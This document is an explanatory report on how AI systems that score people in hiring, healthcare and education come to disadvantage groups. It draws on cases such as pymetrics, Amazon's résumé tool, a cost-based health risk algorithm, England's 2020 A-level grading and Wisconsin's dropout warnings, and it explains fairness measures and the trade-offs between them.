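# Avoiding discrimination in AI systems that make decisions about people in education, healthcare and hiring

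## How AI decision systems come to disadvantage some groups

An AI decision system is software that scores, ranks or judges people, and whose results decide or influence what happens to them. Employers use such systems to choose whom to interview, hospitals to estimate which patients are at risk, and schools and universities to grade work or flag students who may drop out. Some groups do worse under these systems even though the software seldom contains a rule that mentions race, sex or disability. This is usually because of ordinary design choices: what the developers set the system to predict, whose records they had, and where the employer or hospital set the cutoff.

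The best figures on how common these systems are come from hiring, though they are a few years old. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 report from Harvard Business School and Accenture estimating that over 90% of US employers screen or rank applicants with algorithms. By May 2023, one vendor, HireVue, had over 60% of the Fortune 100 and eight of the ten largest federal agencies as customers. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that many workers now apply for jobs through AI screeners. In healthcare, *Bias-Mitigated AI as a Foundation for Resilient and Effective Health Systems* (Barbosa da Silva, Birminghamm and colleagues, 2026) describes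 a rapid spread from diagnosis to disease surveillance and the prediction of individual risk, but gives no figures.

### One application, start to finish

Most systems share the same parts. One example is the system that the vendor pymetrics uses to screen job applicants with online games. Bommasani and colleagues obtained its records for December 2018 to December 2022, which cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers.

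Suppose someone applies for an analyst's job at one of those employers. The employer has already picked at least 50 people who do that job, and the past data are pymetrics' records of how they play the games. The vendor labels these employees as positive examples and a random set of profiles from its database as negative ones, and trains a model to tell them apart. The target, meaning the recorded outcome a system learns to predict, is therefore whether someone is a current employee. The applicant plays 12 or 16 games, which measure traits such as processing speed, trust and appetite for risk, and the model turns the results into a score between 0 and 1.

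The system then applies a threshold, labelling applications that score above 0.5 "recommend" and those that score below it "do not recommend". On average, 41.8% of applications are labelled "do not recommend". The employer decides what to do with these recommendations. Because the average position drew 2,404 applications, too many for anyone to read, Bommasani and colleagues infer that no human reviews the applications labelled "do not recommend", and treat them as rejected. They could not see what hiring managers did with the recommendations, and some clients asked for finer grades than a yes or no.

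A language model, an AI model trained on text, scores candidates differently. The employer gives it the job advertisement, the résumé and a written instruction, perhaps to rate the candidate from 1 to 10, and it returns a number. Nobody has trained it on who did well at this firm, so the instruction takes the place of the target, and the score depends on associations in an enormous body of text that the employer has never seen. An advantage is that the firm's own hiring history does not carry over, but the model processes everything on the page, including the name, the school, the clubs and the gap in employment, and rewording the instruction can change the scores. A 7 out of 10 also has no fixed meaning until someone compares such scores with what later happened. An auditor of the pymetrics design can ask who the 50 employees were, whereas the practical way to audit a language model is to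 give it résumés and compare the results.

### Where the unfairness gets in

A system trained to find people like the current staff will favor applicants who resemble them, even in ways unrelated to the job. If the 50 analysts are mostly men, and men and women tend to play the games differently, the score will reflect that difference whether or not it has anything to do with analysis. The negative examples make this worse because they are random profiles, not people who did the job badly, so nothing in the training data shows what failure at the job looks like.

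Who is represented in the training data matters as much as what the system is trained to predict. Barbosa da Silva and colleagues describe a skin-cancer detector that learned mainly from images of light-skinned people, and its diagnostic accuracy was nearly halved on Black patients' lesions. They also describe heart-risk models that were built largely on men's records and for years missed heart attacks in women, whose symptoms can differ.

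Proxies, which are measured variables that stand in for something else, can also disadvantage a group. A proxy may be less accurate for one group. The pulse oximeter, a clip that estimates blood oxygen, reads too high on darker skin, and the error carries over into a risk model that uses its readings. A proxy may also reveal a protected trait. The name of a women's college on a résumé indicates the applicant's sex, so a model with no field for sex can still sort applicants by sex. Deleting the obvious fields is therefore a weak defence. The pymetrics games contain no overt demographic information and the vendor tried to remove bias from every model, yet Bommasani and colleagues still found racial disparities in the recommendations.

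Raising the cutoff score can put a group at a greater relative disadvantage, even when the model and the scores stay the same. Say 80 of 100 men and 72 of 100 women clear a low cutoff. If the employer raises it until only 20 men and 12 women clear it, women's chances fall from 90% of men's to 60%. Under the EEOC's *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), an employer should normally set a cutoff to match acceptable proficiency in the workforce, which leaves less room for raising it merely to reduce the number of candidates.

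Finally, even a sound score can do harm, depending on where and how people use it. Barbosa da Silva and colleagues note that an algorithm from a well-equipped teaching hospital may perform poorly in a rural clinic with different patients. A college could use a dropout score to send tutors to struggling students, but it could also use the score to steer those students away from hard courses.

Applicants can also be disadvantaged repeatedly when several employers use the same system. Because pymetrics stored the results of its 12 common games and reused them for 330 days, one poor session could affect a person's applications with each of them. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% were recommended for none of them, more than independent decisions would produce. By comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which researchers sent about 83,000 invented applications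 to 108 large US companies, and found that rejection everywhere was about as common as chance predicts. In a simulation with the pymetrics models, applicants needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. The researchers had no outside measure of applicants' quality, so they could not tell whether the people rejected everywhere would have done the jobs well.

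### Amazon's résumé tool

The best-known failure of this kind is an Amazon recruiting tool. Dastin (2018) described it for Reuters in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, drawing on five people familiar with the project. From 2014, an Amazon team built software to rate job candidates from one to five stars. The team made 500 models for particular jobs and locations, covering some 50,000 terms from past résumés. Those résumés came from a ten-year period, and most were from men.

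By 2015 Amazon knew that its hiring tool was not rating candidates for software and other technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. The tool gave little weight to skills that most applicants listed, such as programming languages, and favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". It lowered a candidate's score for the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and for a degree from either of two women's colleges. *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, written by Goodman for the American Civil Liberties Union, explains that software that looks for résumés resembling past ones is virtually certain to reproduce the existing workforce.

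Amazon's developers edited the models to ignore the terms they had found, but nobody could guarantee that the models would not sort candidates in other discriminatory ways. A model that ignores a particular word can still use the candidate's college or, if that is also removed, the candidate's choice of verbs.

Dastin's sources described problems with Amazon's tool besides sexism, though people often retell the story as if sexism were the only reason Amazon dropped it. The software also recommended unqualified people for all manner of jobs, with results close to random, and executives lost hope in it and disbanded the team by early 2017. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, though it did not dispute that they had looked at the recommendations. The case is good evidence of how a proxy works, but because Dastin gives no figure for how much mentioning women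 lowered a résumé's score, it is poor evidence of the size of the effect.

### Counting who gets through

Measuring the size of an effect requires a few rates. The table gives invented counts for two groups of applicants. The positive prediction is "recommend", so a false positive is a person the system wrongly recommends, and a false negative is a capable person it does not recommend.

| | Group A | Group B |
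|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Able to do the job | 50 | 50 |
| Recommended | 50 | 35 |
| Able and recommended | 40 | 27 |
| Not able but recommended (false positives) | 10 | 8 |
| Able but not recommended (false negatives) | 10 | 23 |
| Not able and not recommended | 40 | 42 |

The base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome being predicted, here the ability to do the job, and it is 50% in both groups. The selection rate is the share that receives the favourable decision, and it is 50% in group A and 35% in group B. The system rejects 10 of the 50 capable applicants in group A (20%) and 23 of the 50 in group B (46%). The false positive rate, the share of applicants unable to do the job who are selected, is slightly lower in group B (8 of 50) than in group A (10 of 50), so both differences in error rates disadvantage group B in this example.

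If only 35 people in group B could do the job, a system that made no mistakes would recommend exactly those 35, and the selection rate would be the same as before. A gap in selection rates is therefore a reason to investigate, but what it means depends on the base rates and the errors. Employers rarely know both, because they learn how the people they hired performed but almost nothing about the people they turned away, so they don't see most false negatives. The discussion of choosing a fairness goal covers which of these rates should match across groups.

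### Different treatment and adverse impact

Lawyers distinguish two kinds of discrimination. In disparate treatment, an employer treats people differently because of a trait, for example by instructing a language model to mark down older candidates. In disparate impact, also called adverse impact, an employer applies the same neutral rule to everyone, but the rule disadvantages some groups more than others, as when a minimum height requirement excludes more women than men. Disparate impact does not require intent, so the concept fits AI systems well, where such effects are usually unintended.

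An unequal result of this kind is not automatically unlawful. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the person suing must first trace the result to a specific hiring step. The employer must then prove that the step is related to the job and that the business needs it (National Law Review, *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda*, 2026). Burrows reduces this to whether the screen measures what the job requires. Under the EEOC's guidelines, an employer choosing between two procedures that are about equally valid should use the one with less adverse impact.

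The US federal government is withdrawing its support for disparate impact, the principle that a policy can be discriminatory if it disproportionately harms one group, even unintentionally. The Justice Department has concluded that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional because they pressured employers to discriminate by race. The EEOC plans to rescind them and has sent the proposal to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Rescission would not change Title VII, and private plaintiffs could still sue. The Education Department has already stopped treating school policies that disproportionately harm one group as discriminatory unless the discrimination is intentional, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).

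### The four-fifths rule

The guidelines also supply the field's most common measure, the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. In the table, that is 35% divided by 50%, or 0.7. Federal agencies generally take a ratio under four-fifths (0.8) as evidence of adverse impact.

It is a rule of thumb, and a small sample can easily mislead it. Bommasani and colleagues therefore also require the gap to be statistically significant, using the test

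z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

where s₁ and s₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ the numbers of applicants, and p the selection rate of both groups together. The result measures the gap against the variation that chance alone would produce, and 1.96 is the usual bar. For 50 of 100 against 35 of 100, z is about 2.1, which passes. For 10 of 20 against 7 of 20 the impact ratio is still 0.7, but z is about 1.0 and the gap could easily be luck. The guidelines allow for this, and they also work the other way: a ratio above 0.8 can still count as adverse impact if the difference is significant in both statistical and practical terms. They do not cover discrimination by age or disability at all.

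Whether an audit finds adverse impact can depend on how it groups the data. Across all pymetrics positions combined, the system recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, and no racial group's ratio fell below 0.8. Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately, arguing that the guidelines concern particular jobs at particular employers. About 10.6% of positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants, and those positions received 25.9% of applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.3% of positions and 14.7% of applications. The true extent is probably greater, since about 60% of applicants didn't report their race and the researchers left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants reported theirs.

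## Decide what to predict, and whether prediction will help

Developers can seldom train a system to predict exactly what they want to know, such as how much care a patient needs, because nobody has recorded it. They use a recorded outcome instead. If that outcome differs from what they want to know more for one group than for another, a system that predicts it accurately will still disadvantage that group. Hiring models trained on current employees have this problem, but the best-documented case comes from American healthcare.

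### Predicting cost instead of illness

Many US hospitals and insurers run programmes that give patients with complex health needs extra appointments and a dedicated team of nurses. Because places are expensive, the hospitals and insurers use commercial software to decide who should get one. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the scores, inputs and target of one widely used product at a large academic hospital, for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients between 2013 and 2015. The software used a year of insurance claims, which covered diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race, to predict each patient's total medical costs for the next year. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider enrolling their patients above the 55th.

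The score predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to qualify. At the same score, Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes and anaemia.

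The reason is that hospitals and insurers spend an average of $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of cover can't explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues point to the obstacles poorer patients face in getting to a doctor, and to discrimination and distrust. Because of this gap in spending, predicting cost more accurately would not have helped.

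The study's best-known figure is that correcting the bias would raise the share of Black patients among those automatically put forward from 17.7% to 46.5%. It comes from a simulation in which the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. They measured illness with data that no model could have had in advance. To test a real change of target, they trained three new models on the hospital's own data and examined the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

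| Target | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients. This gain was smaller than in the simulation, but a hospital could actually achieve it. The illness model finds fewer of the most expensive patients, so a hospital that runs the programme to save money might reasonably prefer to predict avoidable cost. The illness target can also understate the needs of patients who rarely see a doctor, because they will have fewer diagnoses on record.

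Doctors did little to correct the ranking. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had picked at random among patients with the same scores, 18.3% would have been Black, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias: at equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. It then worked with the researchers to test, on past data, a target that combined health and cost. This cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758, and they hoped to include the change in a later version. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) still describes tools that predict cost as widely deployed. It attributes this to the available data rather than to naivety, since hospitals collect much of their data for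 billing and so already have records of cost. In *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, Tzortzatou Nanopoulou (2026) suggests that the people who ran and oversaw the software may not have understood it well enough to question it, but she presents this as an untested hypothesis.

### Judging students by their school's past results

The target used for England's exam grades in 2020 had a different fault. It described the school more than the student. The government had cancelled exams because of the pandemic, and Ofqual, the exams regulator, used an algorithm to award A-levels, the qualifications on which universities base most offers. Teachers submitted a grade for each student and ranked the students in each subject, but for most classes Ofqual used only the rankings. It used the school's results in that subject over the previous three years, adjusted for how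 well the new students had done in earlier exams, to calculate how many of each grade the school should receive. It then assigned those grades in rank order.

Ofqual's method for setting A-level grades in 2020 relied on each school's past results, so a school's best physics student was unlikely to get the top grade if nobody there had earned it in the previous three years. Very small classes kept their teachers' grades, which were usually more generous, and this helped private schools, where small classes are more common. The method lowered about 39% of teachers' grades. The government abandoned it four days after students received their results, and let them keep the higher of their teacher's grade and Ofqual's.

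Ofqual had reason to distrust the teachers' grades, which would have raised the share of A and A* grades from about a quarter to well over a third in one year. Its method kept the national results steady. But a student who needed a particular grade for a university place had no way to earn it, because the number of those grades at each school depended largely on the results of earlier students.

### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

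Even a target that records the right thing about the right person may not help. From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin ran the Dropout Early Warning System, which scored students in the years before high school and at its start. According to the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*, the score represented a student's chance, from 0 to 100, of graduating within four years of starting high school. The system calculated it from attendance, suspensions, changes of school, test results, and the student's school and demographic traits. It labeled students "high risk" if their score plus the margin of error was below 78.5.

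Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, compared the risk scores of about 215,000 eighth-graders with whether they later graduated on time. Nearly 97% of the students labelled low risk did, as did 83% of those at moderate risk and just under 70% of those at high risk. Given one student who graduated on time and one who didn't, the score rated the second as higher risk about 80% of the time. That is good for a prediction made four years ahead. But if a high-risk label is treated as a prediction that the student won't graduate on time, most of those labels were false positives.

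The scores were not calibrated and were too pessimistic about everyone, especially White students. Among students with an 80% graduation rate, White students had scores of around 35 and non-White students around 60. A school that started with the lowest scores and worked up would have reached White students before non-White students who were just as likely to drop out, even though the scores were closer to the actual graduation rates for non-White students.

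Perdomo and colleagues tested whether the warnings helped by comparing students just above and just below the cutoffs. These students are nearly alike, but only those below a cutoff receive the more serious label and the attention that should come with it, so any difference in their graduation rates should be due to the label. Being labeled high rather than moderate risk raised the chance of graduating on time by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.0 to 11.6), so the warnings may have done nothing or a lot of good. This estimate covers only the 1,888 students closest to that cutoff, in districts that logged on to the system at least once a year.

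The same researchers then asked whether Wisconsin needed individual scores. They trained one model on all the data and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as size, average test scores and local income. Of the 11% of students whom the full model ranked as most at risk, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% for the school-based model. If support adds 5 percentage points to a student's chance of graduating, it produces about as many extra graduates in either group, because hardly any of these students were sure to graduate without it. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that predictions for whole schools or districts were also much easier to act on. For example, a state can reduce class sizes for a school but not for one student.

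This argument assumes that support would help students on both lists equally, which nobody has tested in Wisconsin. Ranking schools also overlooks struggling students in good ones. Under the full model, about 10% of the students tested had less than a 90% chance of graduating but weren't on the school-based list. The ranking works because Wisconsin is so segregated that five of its more than 500 high schools account for 10% of its dropouts. Perdomo and colleagues warn against applying the result to places like New York City.

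In October 2023 the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction withdrew the scores and told districts it wanted to explore tools that would meet the current needs of schools and students. It did not mention the evaluation, and it asked schools to keep using their own data to prevent dropouts.

### Why risk is different from benefit

A dropout score estimates what will happen to a student without support, but the benefit of support is the difference between that outcome and what would happen with it. A student who misses school because she works to support her family may be at very high risk, but a tutor may make no difference to her. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person, so estimating the benefit requires a randomised trial or strong assumptions about past data. Schools and hospitals estimate risk largely because they need only old records to do it.

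*Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) analyses two trials with over 53,000 community college students in New York, in which some students received texts and emails reminding them to renew their financial aid. The reminders raised the share who filed by the deadline from 37% to 43% in 2017 and from 38% to 50% in 2018. The paper then compares ways of choosing who gets reminders if the college can send them to only half the students. Choosing the students least likely to file, who seem to need reminders most, did very poorly. Starting with students whose likelihood of filing was in the middle worked best, and for 2017 the paper's preferred method kept about 75% of the benefit of reminding everyone.

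Their simplest successful model explains this by assuming that a reminder multiplies every student's odds of filing by the same amount, say 1.3. A student with a 50% chance then rises to about 57%, but a student with a 5% chance rises only to about 6%. A small push, such as a reminder, therefore helps people most when they are about as likely to act as not. More substantial help, like a grant or a year of tutoring, could follow a different pattern.

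Evidence from other kinds of help is more favourable to risk scores. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (Sharma and Wilder, 2024) reanalysed five trials of grants to very poor families in India, job training, small school classes, acupuncture for headaches and a remedy for sore throats after surgery. In most of them, people at higher risk gained more on average, but gains varied a great deal in ways that risk did not explain. Choosing people by estimated benefit did much better than choosing them by risk, even for a policymaker who cares most about the worst-off. However, Sharma and Wilder got that result by giving their model part of the outcomes in advance. With the data that most of the trials collected, the estimates weren't good enough.

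Risk is therefore often the best available guide, and an organisation may also choose to help the neediest people first even if others would gain more. Liu and colleagues accept this as a reason to use risk but want organisations to state it openly. The care programme that Obermeyer and colleagues studied was based on the assumption that patients with the greatest needs would benefit most. Predicting illness instead of cost gives a better measure of need but does not test that assumption.

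### When prediction does help

The strongest argument for prediction is that the alternative is rarely a careful decision about each person. Without a score, a hospital or housing office may serve people in order of arrival, or leave the choice to whoever is on duty. At the hospital in Obermeyer and colleagues' study, the patients who enrolled had 3.3% of all active chronic conditions. If the hospital had filled the same number of places by predicted illness, the patients selected would have had 7.6%, and 29.2% of them would have been Black.

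Trials in schools have also found benefits. Faria, Sorensen and colleagues (2017), in *Getting students on track for graduation*, randomly assigned 73 high schools in three Midwestern states either to use an early warning system or to carry on as usual. After a year, the schools with the system had fewer students who were chronically absent or had failed a course. The system had no detectable effect on suspensions, grade averages or credits earned, according to AIR's *New Study Shows Early Warning Intervention and Monitoring System Helps Get Students*. REL Midwest's *Early Warning Intervention and Monitoring System* reports that these benefits appeared even though only two of the schools using the system carried out the full programme to a moderate or high level, and eight stopped during the year. A year was too short to show whether more students would graduate.

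Liu and colleagues report that in a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, advising guided by student data raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. Students received both advising and data-driven monitoring, so the trial can't show how much of the gain came from prediction. Liu and colleagues also describe hospital warning systems for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Some led to more treatment, and one coincided with fewer deaths in a before-and-after comparison. But external testing of a widely used model found that it missed 67% of patients with sepsis and raised alerts on 18% of all hospital patients.

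Money spent on a better model could also go towards helping more people. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) uses a ratio to compare the two:

prediction-access ratio = marginal value of expanding access / marginal value of better prediction

Suppose a college could reach six more students who are in real trouble by adding ten tutoring places, or three more by improving its model and keeping the places it has. The ratio of the two gains is 2, so the extra places are better value unless they cost more than twice as much as improving the model.

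### Questions to ask about a target

Before training a model, developers should find out what the target records and how it was recorded. They should then compare it, for each group, with a second measure of what they care about, as Obermeyer and colleagues did when they compared risk scores with blood pressure and blood sugar. Measuring accuracy on the target alone won't expose a mismatch between the two, since the cost model predicted cost accurately.

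They also need to know who was never measured, such as rejected job applicants or patients who stay away from hospital. In Wisconsin, students without enough data from the previous year had a blank instead of a score. The department warned schools that a blank did not mean a student was safe, and told them to investigate. A student who has just moved to the state may well need help and would be easy to miss.

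Someone must then be able to say what will happen to a person with a high score. Wisconsin's education department recommended that schools prioritize students labeled high-risk, but did not require it, and the support varied from school to school. If there are too few places for everyone who qualifies, a lottery among people with similar scores is a fair way to fill them, and it will show whether the support works. Madaio, Mayfield and colleagues (2021) object in *Beyond "Fairness"* that work on fairness in education tends to assume the system is beneficial and to check only whether it performs equally well for each group. Developers can correct errors in a college's warning system without knowing whether flagging students helps them.

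The last step is to try a simpler rule on the same past records and see how much its list of people differs from the model's. The early warning system in the Midwestern trial flagged students by attendance, suspensions, grades and credits, which any school already has. Trials of tutoring software have mostly found better grades and test scores, but Gillani, Eynon and colleagues (2023) point out in *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* that it is unclear how much of this is due to machine learning and how much to simple rules, such as moving a student on after three correct answers in a row. If a school gets nearly the same list from attendance and grades, it has little reason to collect the more than 40 pieces of information on each child that Wisconsin's system used.

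## Choose a fairness goal

Once developers have chosen a target, they have to decide what should be equal between groups. A system could select the same share of each group, make mistakes equally often in each, or give scores that mean the same thing for everyone. When groups have different base rates, almost no system can meet all three goals, so somebody has to choose among them. The right choice depends partly on how the decision affects people.

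### One system under several definitions

Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply for jobs, and 500 people in group A and 200 in group B are qualified. In each group, the system selects 80% of the qualified people, and 80% of the people it selects are qualified. A false positive here is an unqualified person whom the system selects.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 500 | 200 |
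| Not qualified | 500 | 800 |
| Selected | 500 | 200 |
| Qualified and selected | 400 | 160 |
| Not qualified but selected (false positives) | 100 | 40 |
| Qualified but not selected (false negatives) | 100 | 40 |

D = 1 means the system selects a person, Y = 1 means the person is qualified, and P is the share of people. Four common fairness goals each require a different share to be equal across groups.

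| Goal | What must match | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal selection rates | P(D = 1) | 50% | 20% |
| Equal opportunity | P(D = 1 given Y = 1), the true positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| Equal error rates | The true positive rate and P(D = 1 given Y = 0), the false positive rate | 80% and 20% | 80% and 5% |
| Equal precision | P(Y = 1 given D = 1) | 80% | 80% |

The system achieves equal opportunity and equal precision. Its selection rates are unequal, with an impact ratio of 0.4. Its error rates are also unequal, because an unqualified person in group A is four times as likely to be selected as one in group B.

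*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed equal error rates as a fairness goal, and a looser version, called equal opportunity, for decisions where selection is an advantage. Under equal opportunity, qualified people must have the same chance of being selected whatever their group, but unqualified people's chances may differ between groups.

Calibration applies to scores, not to yes-or-no decisions. A score S is calibrated if, for every value s and every group g,

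P(Y = 1 given S = s and group = g) = s

so that of the people scored 70%, about 70% are qualified in each group. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, uses a weaker version: people with the same score must be equally likely to have the outcome, even if the score doesn't match that likelihood. Wisconsin's dropout scores failed even the weaker version, since White students graduated more often than non-White students with the same score.

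A calibrated score can still have different precision in different groups. Precision is an average over everyone above the cutoff, so it will be higher in a group whose selected members mostly score 90% than in one whose selected members mostly score 60%.

### Why the goals conflict

The gap in false positive rates in the example follows from arithmetic. Take N applicants with base rate p. The number of qualified people selected is TPR × p × N, where TPR is the true positive rate. If PPV is the precision, then each qualified person selected comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV unqualified ones, or one for every four at a precision of 80%. Multiplying these gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the (1 − p) × N unqualified applicants gives the false positive rate:

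FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR

The false positive rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 20%, for group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 5%, for group B. These rates differ only because the groups' base rates differ. To raise group B's false positive rate to 20% while still finding 80% of its qualified members, the system would have to select 160 unqualified people instead of 40, and its precision in group B would fall to 50%.

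Chouldechova used this identity to prove that yes-or-no predictions with equal precision in two groups cannot also have equal error rates when the groups' base rates differ. An exception is possible if the system never selects an unqualified person. Its precision is then 100% and its false positive rate is zero in both groups, even if it misses many qualified people.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a related result for scores. It considers three conditions: calibration within each group, the same average score across groups for people who have the outcome, and the same average score across groups for people who don't. A score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. Even coming close on all three requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates.

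*The impossibility of "fairness"* (Miconi, 2017) adds the ratio of people selected to people qualified, which is 1 in both groups of the example. If base rates differ and the system makes errors of both kinds, groups with equal ratios cannot have the same false positive and false negative rates. Nor can predictions be equally reliable across the groups for both the people selected and the people rejected. Some individual measures can still match. In the example, the ratio, precision and true positive rate are equal across the groups, but 80% of the people rejected in group A are unqualified, compared with 95% in group B.

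A more accurate system reduces the conflict. If precision in the example rose to 95%, the false positive rates would be about 4% and 1%, a gap of 3 percentage points instead of 15.

*Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation* (2022) points out that a yes-or-no decision can also have equal error rates across groups when the score behind it is calibrated. An employer could keep one calibrated score and set a different cutoff for each group. This is consistent with the result from Kleinberg and colleagues, whose conditions concern average scores. However, precision at the cutoffs would then differ between groups, as Chouldechova's result requires.

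Both proofs grew out of a dispute over COMPAS, software that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants in a Florida county who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White defendants to have been rated high risk. The developer replied that a high-risk rating was about equally accurate for both groups. Both claims were correct. In the data that Miconi reanalysed, 51.4% of Black and 39.3% of White defendants reoffended, so a rating that was equally accurate for both groups had to produce some gap in error rates. The records may still have been unfair, because they came from arrests, and police may arrest Black and White people at different rates for the same offence.

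### Comparing individuals instead of groups

A system can satisfy any of these group goals and still treat two similar people very differently. Dwork and colleagues, whose proposal Hardt and colleagues summarise, would require similar people to have similar chances. In symbols, for any two people x and x′,

difference between M(x) and M(x′) ≤ d(x, x′)

where M(x) is a person's chance of each decision and d measures how much two people differ for the task at hand. The difficulty is choosing d. If two applicants have the same grades but one earned them while working nights, someone has to decide whether they are similar, and that is much of the fairness question. Both sides of the COMPAS dispute could claim to treat like cases alike, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* points out. ProPublica compared people who behaved alike afterwards, and the developer compared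 people with the same score.

Causal definitions ask what would have happened under different circumstances. Nilforoshan and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, sort them into two families. One limits the effect of a protected trait on the decision. If D(a) is the decision a person would receive as a member of group a, such a definition might require

P(D(a) = 1 given X = x) = P(D(b) = 1 given X = x)

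where X is the information about the person. A paired test is a crude check of this kind, since it changes a name on a résumé and compares the decisions.

Goals in the other family depend on how the decision would affect people. For tutoring, such a goal might require that, among students who would graduate only with a tutor, the same share in each group gets one. This is closer to what a college cares about, but nobody can observe the same student both with and without a tutor.

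It is also unclear what it would mean to change only a person's group. Suppose a hiring model favours mathematics graduates. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argue that society steers men towards mathematics and women away from it, so a woman's degree subject can't be neatly separated from her sex. Nilforoshan and colleagues raise a more practical objection. They show that for policies designed to satisfy either family of definitions, there is almost always an unconstrained policy that every stakeholder with preferences in a large, natural class would prefer.

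### A single cutoff for everyone

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, defend a simple policy: estimate each person's chance of the outcome as accurately as possible, then apply one cutoff to everyone. The costs of mistakes determine the cutoff. If rejecting a qualified person costs b and selecting an unqualified one costs c, it is worth selecting a person with score s when s × b is more than (1 − s) × c, that is, when

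s > c/(b + c)

If missing a qualified person and selecting an unqualified one are equally bad, the cutoff is a 50% chance of being qualified. If missing a qualified person is three times as bad, the cutoff falls to 25%. A higher cutoff for one group would mean rejecting people who are more likely to be qualified than some of those accepted from the other group.

This policy needs calibrated scores. Long (2020) argues in *Fairness in machine learning* that miscalibration amounts to using the wrong cutoff. If a score of 50% means a 60% chance for group B, a cutoff of 50% holds group B to a stricter standard.

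Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, goes further and argues that calibration is the only one of eleven proposed statistical criteria that fairness might require. Hedden imagines people who each receive a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads and are then randomly assigned to two rooms. Room A has 12 people with 75% coins and 8 with 12.5% coins. Room B has 10 people with 60% coins and 10 with 40% coins. In each room, 10 of the 20 coins land heads. An algorithm reads each label and predicts heads if it is above 50%. Hedden argues that this is fair to both rooms, yet the false positive rate is 30% in room A and 40% in room B, the false negative rates are 10% and 40%, and precision is 75% and 60%. The predictions violate every criterion except calibration, even though the base rates are equal. The error rates differ because the chances in room B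 are closer to 50%, which makes its coin flips harder to predict.

The example shows that unequal error rates need not mean unfair prediction. But people in the two rooms differ only by luck, whereas race and sex affect schooling, income and the records that a system uses. Hedden accepts that real groups differ in this way and that failing the other criteria can be evidence of unfairness. He also accepts that a fair prediction can lead to an unfair decision. Hertweck (2023), in *People are not coins*, summarises the reply that morally different kinds of prediction need different fairness constraints. Lazar and Stone, also discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, hold that lower accuracy for a disadvantaged group is unfair if developers could improve it without unreasonably worsening predictions for others.

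People can also use calibrated scores to discriminate deliberately. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that scores people only by neighbourhood, ignoring their income and credit history, because it wants to refuse minority applicants. If minority and majority applicants in the same neighbourhood default equally often, the scores are calibrated, but the bank turns away reliable borrowers who live in poorer areas. Developers therefore have to check what information a score leaves out as well as whether it is calibrated.

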